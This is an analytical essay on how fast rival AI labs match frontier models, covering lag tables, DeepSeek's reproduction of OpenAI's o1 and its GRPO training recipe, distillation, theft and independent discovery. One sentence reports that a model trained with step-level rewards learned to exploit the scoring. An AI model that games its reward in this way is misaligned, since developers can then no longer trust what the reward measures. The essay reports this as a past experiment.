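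The next row would depend on whether one counts a model that is not on general sale. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 33 days after GPT-5.4 Pro came out, but did not release Fable 5 to the public until 96 days after GPT-5.4 Pro. Some large American companies also take longer to catch up than the first rival to do so. Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, was about two months behind Opus 4.6. Google had no public model level with GPT-5.4 Pro in Epoch AI's data when the series ended on 28 May, 84 days after that model's release.

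By the autumn the labs were close together again, as the three-way tie at 53 on the Intelligence Index suggests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI gave it a record score of 174 on the ECI. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The lag between these two models was a matter of days, compared with the almost one year Anthropic had needed to match GPT-4.

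### Is the gap widening or narrowing?

The main series give different answers:

| Date | Leader | Follower | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | GPT-3 | HyperCLOVA | Public announcement, similar size | 12 |
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | ECI | 12 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 | First Chinese model to pass it | ECI | 14 |
| 2023 to December 2025 | American models | Chinese models | ECI, daily average | 7 (range 4–14) |
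| January 2023 to October 2025 | Frontier models | Open-weight models | ECI, average | 3 |
| January to May 2026 | Closed models | Open-weight models | ECI, daily average | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| January to September 2025 | Closed models | Open-weight models | AISI hacking tests | 6–10 |
| July 2026 | Closed models | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI hacking tests | 4–7 |
| October 2026 | Closed models | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI hacking index | 6–7 |
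| April 2026 | American models | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | 8 |
| June 2026 | American models | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, four fields | 6 |
| December 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | DeepSeek V3 | Intelligence Index | 9.8 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
| 3 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 3.1 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ECI | near zero |

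The gap between American labs has clearly narrowed since GPT-4. The gap between American and Chinese models has also narrowed, but mostly before mid-2026, and measurements since then are mixed. Open-weight models' average lag on the ECI has grown by a month, which means little given the change in who leads the field. The gap has shrunk in AISI's hacking figures and in CAISI's, but the change of subjects makes CAISI's drop hard to trust.

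Sources disagree most about open-weight models since the start of 2025. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?*, which analysed 17 benchmarks, found almost the reverse, with the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* also disputes that the gap has narrowed, because open-weight models had still not caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models after 11 months.

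V3 and R1 were released less than four weeks apart, but a trend line for the lag slopes down if it starts at V3 and up if it starts at R1. The 9.8-month peak also depends on using the Intelligence Index, which rates V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. On Epoch AI's ECI scores from October 2025, V3 was more than five points above Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed model to reach its level was o1-preview, from September 2024, which makes the lag 3.5 months. If the ECI is right about V3, most of the apparent narrowing since V3 disappears.

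SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the record into eras, each with its own benchmarks. This is sensible because a model that has caught up on one era's tests may be far behind on the next era's. For example, the best score on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models about seven months behind on this test, a longer lag than their average on the general index.

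A rival can also stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in capability. With the frontier rising 14 ECI points a year, a rival six months behind is 7 points behind. If the frontier's pace doubled and the rival stayed six months behind, it would be 14 points behind. Interconnects describes open-weight developers as being in this position, always catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

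## How fast were the first reasoning models reproduced?

The best-documented case of rivals catching up with a lab that kept its method secret began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. OpenAI described the model's training only in general terms. Six other labs released reasoning models within six months, and one of them, DeepSeek, published its method in enough detail for outsiders to try it.

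### What OpenAI disclosed and hid

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) named large-scale reinforcement learning as the main ingredient in o1. This is training by trial and error, in which the developer rewards a model for good answers. The paper also charted o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question maths exam for the strongest American high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more compute for training, and as it let the model think longer. Both charts showed compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the compute.

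For several hard problems, the post also included o1-preview's chain of thought, the written steps it works through before answering. OpenAI said the model had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a new approach when one failed.

OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training questions or the rule for giving rewards. Customers saw only a model-written summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave several reasons for this, including user experience, the chance to monitor unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation, and "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took the last to mean that OpenAI did not want other models trained on reasoning it had paid for.

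On the same day, OpenAI published scores for the full o1, which it did not release until 5 December. GPT-4o, its earlier model, solved 9.3 percent of AIME problems at the first attempt, o1-preview 44.6 percent and o1 74.4 percent. Rivals therefore knew in September what scores the method could reach.

### Six labs in 165 days

| Model | Release | Days after o1-preview | Days after full o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
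| DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 15 before |
| Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | 27 November 2024 | 76 | 8 before |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 | 14 |
| Moonshot Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 46 |
| xAI Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 | 74 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 81 |

A lab can release a reasoning model without matching o1. When DeepSeek (2024) launched R1-Lite-Preview, it claimed that the model matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks, AIME and MATH. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, DeepSeek's figures were 52.5 percent against o1-preview's 44.6 on AIME and 91.6 against 85.5 on MATH, but its model led on only three of six benchmarks. A user who tried the model that day also found it level with o1-preview at school competition maths, but weaker at reading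 a story (*DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*).

Alibaba's QwQ was similarly uneven. In *QwQ*, Willison (2024) called it clearly inspired by o1. The model was fairly small, at 32.5 billion parameters, but it beat o1-preview on the AIME maths test with 50 percent. On GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, it scored 54.5 percent to o1-preview's 73.3. Rivals had therefore matched o1-preview's maths performance in about ten weeks but still trailed it in science.

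The lag for DeepSeek-R1 depends heavily on the starting date. It is 130 days (the 4.3 months quoted earlier) from o1-preview, but only 46 days from the release of the full o1, the model that R1 rivalled. It is about 14 months from the first news of the project, in November 2023, when Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a system called Q* that could solve school-level maths problems. Q* is widely regarded as o1's forerunner.

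The 46-day figure correctly measures the lag between two releases, but it understates how long the work took, because DeepSeek had known about the method and o1's scores since September. The 14-month figure probably overstates the lag, since Q* in 2023 was presumably far weaker than o1. The 130-day figure is the most useful for estimating how quickly a rival can reproduce a result once it knows the result is possible.

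### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a language model that it had trained to continue text but not yet to behave as an assistant. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how they first turned it into an experimental reasoning model called R1-Zero. They repeated four steps:

1. They gave the model 32 questions, and it wrote 16 answers to each, with its reasoning first.
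2. A program checked every answer. It compared a maths result with the known solution, or ran a piece of code against tests. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and there was a further reward for keeping to the required layout.
3. The program scored each answer against the other 15 answers to the same question.
4. The training software adjusted the model's parameters to make answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

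The score in the third step, called the advantage, is

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Without the layout reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is almost +4, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the hard questions some of the time.

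DeepSeek calls the method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The usual alternative trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and compute. As safeguards, the fourth step also limits how far a single update can change the model and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 training steps.

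R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 rounds of training. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly went back to check its work, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of doing so. Accuracy jumped after round 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model generated about 600,000 correct solutions. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on these and about 200,000 other examples, then finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

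DeepSeek's reinforcement learning took less than 12 days in all, using 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1. DeepSeek puts the cost at $294,000, including the chip time used to generate training examples and assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. That excludes training V3-Base and the experiments that failed. If the final runs needed only 12 days of the 130-day lag, most of it must have gone into working out what to run, preparing questions and building software, or into other projects.

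Some of DeepSeek's experiments failed. It tried rewarding individual steps of the reasoning instead of only the final answer, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the scoring. DeepSeek also tried the tree search that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game. Early tests on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful gain on AIME.

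### R1 and Kimi k1.5 against o1

OpenAI's o1 improved between September and December, so there are two sets of scores to compare with:

| Benchmark | o1-preview | o1, September | o1, December | Kimi k1.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths), % | 44.6 | 74.4 | 79.2 | 77.5 | 79.8 |
| MATH (maths), % | 85.5 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), percentile | 62 | 89 | 96.6 | 94 | 96.3 |
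| GPQA Diamond (science), % | 73.3 | 77.3 | 75.7 | – | 71.5 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing), % | – | – | 61.7 | – | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall), % | – | – | 47.0 | – | 30.1 |

R1 had caught up with o1 in mathematics and contest programming, which its training rewarded most directly because a program can check the answers. It still trailed o1 by 8 points in code editing and 17 points in recalling facts. On GPQA Diamond, it scored slightly below even o1-preview, although the less polished R1-Zero reached 75.8 percent.

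DeepSeek used OpenAI's own December scores for o1 because it had trouble reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China, so differences of a point or two mean little. Memorised questions probably do not explain R1's maths results. On the 2025 AIME, which did not exist when DeepSeek trained R1, R1 solved 75 percent of the problems and o1 solved 80 percent.

Whether Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 beat o1 on AIME depends on which o1 score is used. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports 77.5 percent, three points above the September score that Moonshot used for comparison but almost two points below the December score. Kimi k1.5 could also work with images. It beat o1 by 74.9 to 71 on MathVista, a test of maths with pictures, but lost by 70 to 77.3 on MMMU, which covers many university subjects.

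Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. Its figure for o1 is ten times higher, but it calls this a speculative guess, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent relatively little on the later training. The tenfold difference is easy to misread as a measure of how efficiently DeepSeek taught its model to reason. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token, a token being a word or part of one. V3-Base uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

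6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Roughly four fifths of R1's compute went into the base model, before any training in reasoning. If Epoch AI's guess is about right, the difference between R1 and o1 comes mostly from their base models, V3-Base and GPT-4o.

### The small replications

Once DeepSeek had published its method, small groups could test parts of it cheaply. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley released TinyZero, which used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With about $30 of computing, the model learned to try combinations, check them and start again. This reproduced R1-Zero's central finding for one game, but did not produce a model that could reason about other subjects.

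At the start of February 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues presented s1, which they made by training one of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter models on just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Flash Thinking model. It scored 56.7 percent on AIME, above o1-preview, but 59.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, almost 14 points below o1-preview. Because this was distillation, s1 showed how little training data a developer needed to pass on reasoning once some lab let customers see it, but not how to create that reasoning in the first place.

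DeepScaleR, also from February, combined the two routes. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers, and further reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME score from about 29 to 43.1 percent. Its developers announced that it had surpassed o1-preview, which they listed at 40 percent, but OpenAI's own figure for o1-preview was 44.6 percent.

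Each of these projects started from a model that a large company had trained, and two also relied on another model's reasoning, so none reproduced o1 from scratch. They show that the final step was cheap and easy to repeat, at least in maths, but they provide little evidence of how quickly a lab without a strong base model could have done what DeepSeek did.

### What did the rivals draw on?

Much of the groundwork for reasoning models was already public when OpenAI withheld the details of o1. Google researchers showed in 2022 that language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps. STaR, a method published the same year, trains a model on whichever of its own chains of thought lead to correct answers. DeepSeek had its algorithm, GRPO, before o1-preview came out, and had published it seven months earlier, in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning.

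DeepSeek probably learned something from OpenAI's announcement. It had GRPO for seven months without releasing anything like o1, and then released R1-Lite-Preview within ten weeks of o1-preview. The method had failed on DeepSeek's small base models, but the wait for the stronger V3-Base doesn't explain the timing, because R1-Lite-Preview didn't use it. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1-Lite-Preview was smaller than R1 and had a different base. Most likely, the research was already under way and DeepSeek put far more effort into it because of o1's results. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, others commit the resources to do it too.

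The charts may have helped rivals more than the rest of the announcement did. Rivals could see from them that the gains would continue if they kept increasing both training and thinking time, which is expensive to discover by experiment. DeepSeek published its own chart with R1-Lite-Preview, showing that the model's AIME score rose with the length of its reasoning.

Moonshot's work is further evidence that the idea was within reach of several labs. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* dates Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek's R1 to the same day, and the two models were trained in similar ways. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot trained its model on long chains of thought before applying reinforcement learning, according to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*. A second round of reinforcement learning rewarded shorter answers and cut their length on AIME by around 20 percent.

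### Did DeepSeek copy from OpenAI?

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, a more direct route to reproduction, and that it suspected DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer service. OpenAI did not publish its evidence at the time.

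In a later revision of the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek write that V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They deny adding such text on purpose in the final phase of that training. They give V3-Base's knowledge cutoff as July 2024. If that is right, the OpenAI text in its training data came from models older than o1.

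DeepSeek also tested the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that could not have learned from o1's output because it was released in August 2024, before o1. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own assistant version. Its score was more than double GPT-4o's but far below R1-Zero's 77.9 percent. The test shows that the method works without any text from o1, but not how much V3-Base gained from the older OpenAI answers in its training data.

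OpenAI's allegation and DeepSeek's account could both be largely true. DeepSeek's statement about web pages covers the training of V3-Base, and someone at the company could still have collected OpenAI's answers for other purposes. But OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, apart from the published examples, so there was little of it to copy. R1-Zero also learned from rewards alone, without example solutions. Copying might have given DeepSeek a better starting point or saved it some work on data, but it is unlikely to be the main source of R1's reasoning ability.

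### What OpenAI's secrecy achieved

OpenAI's secrecy probably delayed its rivals somewhat. DeepSeek spent some of that time experimenting with tree search and with rewarding individual steps, an approach OpenAI had promoted in a 2023 paper. OpenAI presumably knew which approaches had worked for o1, and a full description would have let DeepSeek skip some of these experiments. Nobody has published an estimate of the delay, but the 130 days already include it.

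OpenAI's secrecy also started late and was incomplete. By September 2024 the main ideas were already in print, and OpenAI then revealed the most useful fact, which was that large-scale reinforcement learning worked and how well. Because OpenAI hid the recipe but advertised the result, the case cannot show how long DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had kept both secret.

A company also has limited legal means of keeping a secret. Contracts and trade-secret law can restrain employees and thieves, but OpenAI could not stop a rival from working out a similar method and publishing it. The secret could therefore last only until a capable rival chose to publish. When DeepSeek did so, it made the method available to everyone else, including groups that could never have found it themselves.

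### Did o3 take longer to match?

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and released it on 16 April 2025. Counting from the announcement instead of the release adds 117 days to every lag behind o3. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, passed o3 on Epoch AI's general index 9.4 months after o3's release, or 13.2 months after its announcement.

Rivals caught up much sooner in mathematics, at least with the version of o3 that OpenAI released. OpenAI announced o3 in December with a score of 96.7 percent on AIME 2024, but it released a different version in April, which scored 91.6 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 92 percent on 25 March, 95 days after the announcement and three weeks before o3's release. An updated R1 scored 91.4 percent on 28 May, 159 days after the announcement.

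DeepSeek took 130 days to match o1 at maths and 159 days to match o3, even though it had its own working training method for most of the second period. By then, getting enough compute and good training questions may have been harder than working out the method.

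## How does a capability reach a rival lab?

DeepSeek had a working recipe for reasoning models for most of the 159 days it took to match o3 at maths, so a rival evidently needs more than a method. What else it needs depends on how the capability reaches it:

| Route | What the rival gets | What the rival still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that something is possible | A goal worth spending on, sometimes with an outline | Find the method and train a model |
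| Papers | A method | Gather data and train a model |
| Released weights | A finished model | Run it, or train it further |
| Staff who move or talk | Details that papers omit, including what failed | Fit them to its own chips and data, then train |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers | Build a good base model and train it on the answers |
| Theft of methods | Much the same as from a paper or a new hire | Train a model |
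| Theft of weights | A finished model | Run it |
| Independent discovery | Nothing | Everything |

### Knowing that it can be done

A rival lab can come close to matching a system from an outline of its design, as happened with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a protein structure prediction contest, by a wide margin at the end of 2020. DeepMind described the design in broad terms at the contest's conference but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published its own system, RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2 in accuracy.

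In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) list five things they knew about AlphaFold 2 from the conference. It started from the raw sequences of related proteins instead of statistics about them. It used attention, the mechanism by which language models connect distant words, to connect distant parts of the protein chain. It passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances within the protein. It then adjusted the positions of the atoms directly. DeepMind had trained all these parts together as one network. The group did not know the exact architecture, the training tricks or the measure of error DeepMind had used.

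Baker's group was well placed to use these hints because its earlier system had been the runner-up in the contest. The group tried many ways of connecting the parts and built a two-track network, like DeepMind's, that clearly beat its contest entry. Adding a third track, for positions in space, improved the results further. UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* announced that the group had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. By Epoch AI's reading of the published chart, the group's RoseTTAFold averaged about 80 percent on a measure of how well a predicted shape matches the real one, and AlphaFold 2 averaged about 90 percent.

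This took about seven months, measured to the date of publication. But RoseTTAFold had already entered a continuous public test on 15 May, five and a half months after the contest.

Baek and colleagues suggest that hardware may explain part of the remaining difference. Their chips had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so they trained on pieces. DeepMind had also used several chips for days to make a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip after finding the related sequences. The gap in training was smaller, as Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much compute as AlphaFold 2. Labs trailing the leader in language models often have a tenth of its compute, so they may get less out of an outline than Baker's group did.

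A lab can reproduce a method long before it releases a model that uses it. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on how followers keep up, has heard that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Anthropic released its first reasoning model 165 days after the announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent more than 90 percent of that time on something other than reproducing the method, such as scaling up, testing or waiting for a good moment to release.

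### Papers and released weights

A published paper spares rival labs from having to find a method themselves, and this helps the leaders as well as the followers. Ho points out that the labs with the most compute still read the academic literature and can copy a rival with less, especially one that releases its model weights. For example, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method GRPO and a way to cut the memory a model needs for long texts, and any American lab was free to use both.

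Chinese labs may gain most from openness because so many of them practise it. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that they build on each other's published work, which lets good methods spread and become standard faster than in Silicon Valley.

The value of a published method depends on how much progress comes from methods in the first place. Suppose a lab missed a whole year of improvements in training. How much more compute would it need to make up for them? *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, discusses three very different answers:

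| Estimate | Extra compute needed after missing one year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (a guess from 2025) | about 4 times |
| Epoch AI (compute needed halves every 8 months) | about 2.8 times |
| The post's own estimate, for learning algorithms only | about 1.3 times |

The post argues that the two higher figures are misleading. Epoch AI's method counts the growing benefit of an old invention, the Transformer design behind nearly all current language models, as new progress. Amodei's figure may include work that only keeps larger groups of chips running as efficiently as smaller ones did. The post's author admits having no experience training language models, so I would treat 1.3 more as a reason to doubt the higher figures than as a measurement.

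The post also covers GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train in 2019. A recent hobby-scale project called nanochat matched it on one set of tests for $73, about 600 times less. The post includes guesses at how much each change contributed to the drop: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning to the hardware and 8 from better data, the largest gain. Frontier labs now pay experts to write training material and don't publish it, so a rival that has read every paper would still lack it.

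### Staff who move or talk

Employees know what their labs' papers leave out, including which experiments failed. According to Lambert, it is accepted in Silicon Valley that researchers go home and chat with friends at other labs about their models' latest technical secrets.

Hiring probably favours the leading labs. Ho estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, which is about a twofold difference after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some researchers leave for labs with less money, as when OpenAI researchers joined the French company Mistral, but others move from universities to the labs with the most compute.

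Nobody has measured how many months this route takes. Economists have studied more generally how companies benefit from each other's research. Ho cites one finding that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology increase their research by 10 percent. That figure covers every way knowledge spreads, and market value is a poor guide to how soon a lab can train a model.

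The lags are consistent with the idea that informal talk helps capabilities spread. Labs around San Francisco often match each other within weeks, while Chinese labs, whose staff hear less of the gossip, usually take months. But the American labs also have far more compute, and the lag data cannot separate the two explanations. Meta is a partial test, because it had plenty of compute and hired heavily from its rivals in 2025. In April 2026 it was still about two months behind, so even expensive new staff did not help it catch up within a year.

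### Distillation

Distillation, in its original, stricter sense, trains a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next word. A customer of a closed model normally sees only the finished text, but training on that text can still give the student a good deal of the teacher's ability.

DeepSeek provided the clearest evidence when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. Epoch AI compares the results:

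| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student kept 91 percent of R1's AIME score, but it uses nearly as many parameters per token as R1, so Alibaba's original training of the model took nearly as much compute per token. The 7-billion-parameter student uses about a fifth as many parameters per token as R1. It kept 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only about 70 percent on AIME and GPQA. The smallest student's GPQA score overstates its ability, because guessing among the test's four possible answers would earn 25 percent.

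The examples came to around 4 billion tokens, about 0.03% of V3-Base's training data. Distillation therefore needs little data if the student model is already good, but someone still has to pay to train that model.

From patchy evidence, Ho weakly guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold. For the Qwen students, the saving in original training compute was several-fold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. Because that figure varies so much with the test, Ho distrusts it and looks for models that kept up across many subjects. Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so a factor of six is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled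 them from, and in head-to-head votes people preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 percent of the time.

A rival that distils a closed model would probably do worse than DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into Qwen. DeepSeek owned R1 and had all of its reasoning, whereas closed labs hide much of their models' reasoning. Distilled models also tend to be weak at recalling facts, and their developers may tune them to particular benchmarks. A rival cannot distil a model that the leader withholds, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

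Reinforcement learning further limits distillation, because a follower still has to build tasks for its model to practise on and pay for the training. Lambert thinks constant distillation explains much of how open-weight developers have kept up, but matters less as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls distillation "not a panacea" and predicts that restricting it would not decide the balance between open and closed models.

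In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. At around 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used on the Qwen models. Lambert thinks that is enough to improve a model noticeably. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

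Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

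The second view fits the technical evidence better. A several-fold saving is large, but Moonshot and DeepSeek also train their own base models and run their own reinforcement learning. Outsiders can sometimes guess which other models' outputs a model was trained on from the words it overuses, and one such analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's Gemini outputs. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on DeepSeek's data.

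### Theft

Stealing a model's weights is the only way a rival could catch up almost immediately. Weights can spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download.

The lag data are some evidence against one kind of theft. A company that stole a frontier model's weights and sold access to the model would show a lag near zero, but the Chinese lag on the ECI never fell below four months between 2023 and 2025. The data would not reveal a government running a stolen model in secret. They also would not reveal stolen methods, because a lab that used them would look like one that had hired good researchers.

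### Independent discovery

Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that it is normal for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases in detail, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. In his account, a discovery becomes likely once the knowledge it needs is widely shared and enough people are working on the problem. Many discoveries that appear to have one discoverer would have had several if others working on the problem had not read the result and stopped.

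The scientists in Merton's cases of multiple discovery worked independently only on the last step, because they drew on the same stock of knowledge. AI labs share the scientific literature and may also share gossip, former colleagues and each other's published scores. When two labs develop the same capability at about the same time, we learn that both could take the last step, but not how long either would have taken without the shared inputs.

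The closest recent pair of results comes from mathematics done by AI. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, and many results in computer science had relied on it since 1999. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI announced in the last week of October 2026 that the hypothesis was false, and Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards.

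Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI announced its result, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. If that date is right, Anthropic did not get the idea from OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI announced first, so it could not have copied the idea from an Anthropic publication. The paper describes the two results as independent and concurrent.

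The two models did share inputs, though. Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, including several recent papers by the computer scientist Petteri Kaski and collaborators on the algebra of tensors, which are tables of numbers with more than two dimensions. OpenAI's model could have learned from the same papers. Both algorithms also count the solutions, which is harder than checking whether one exists, so they may take a similar approach.

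A second pair followed on 23 November. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP are different, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from an n × n table of numbers. It holds that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. The labs proved different lower limits on that number:

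Anthropic: exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

OpenAI: exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4)))

Here Ω means "at least a constant times". Both expressions outgrow every fixed power of n, and Anthropic's grows faster. If OpenAI had adapted Anthropic's proof that afternoon, it would more likely have ended up with the same limit or a better one, so its weaker result suggests separate work. The shared date is weaker evidence, because a lab with a finished proof has every reason to publish within hours of a rival, even if it found the proof weeks earlier.

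The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad produced another near-tie. OpenAI announced a gold-medal result on 19 July and Google DeepMind on 21 July, and both models solved five of the six problems (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). Google's systems had missed gold by a single point in 2024. Because the olympiad takes place only once a year, the announcements came close together whether or not the labs reached this level at about the same time. Both were good enough by July 2025, but one could have got there many months before the other.

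The olympiad labs also had the same target and probably the same method. OpenAI's solutions were in clipped, barely grammatical English, which one reader of that post took to be a normal result of reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek had reported the same problem in R1-Zero. By then every leading lab knew that reinforcement learning improved mathematical reasoning.

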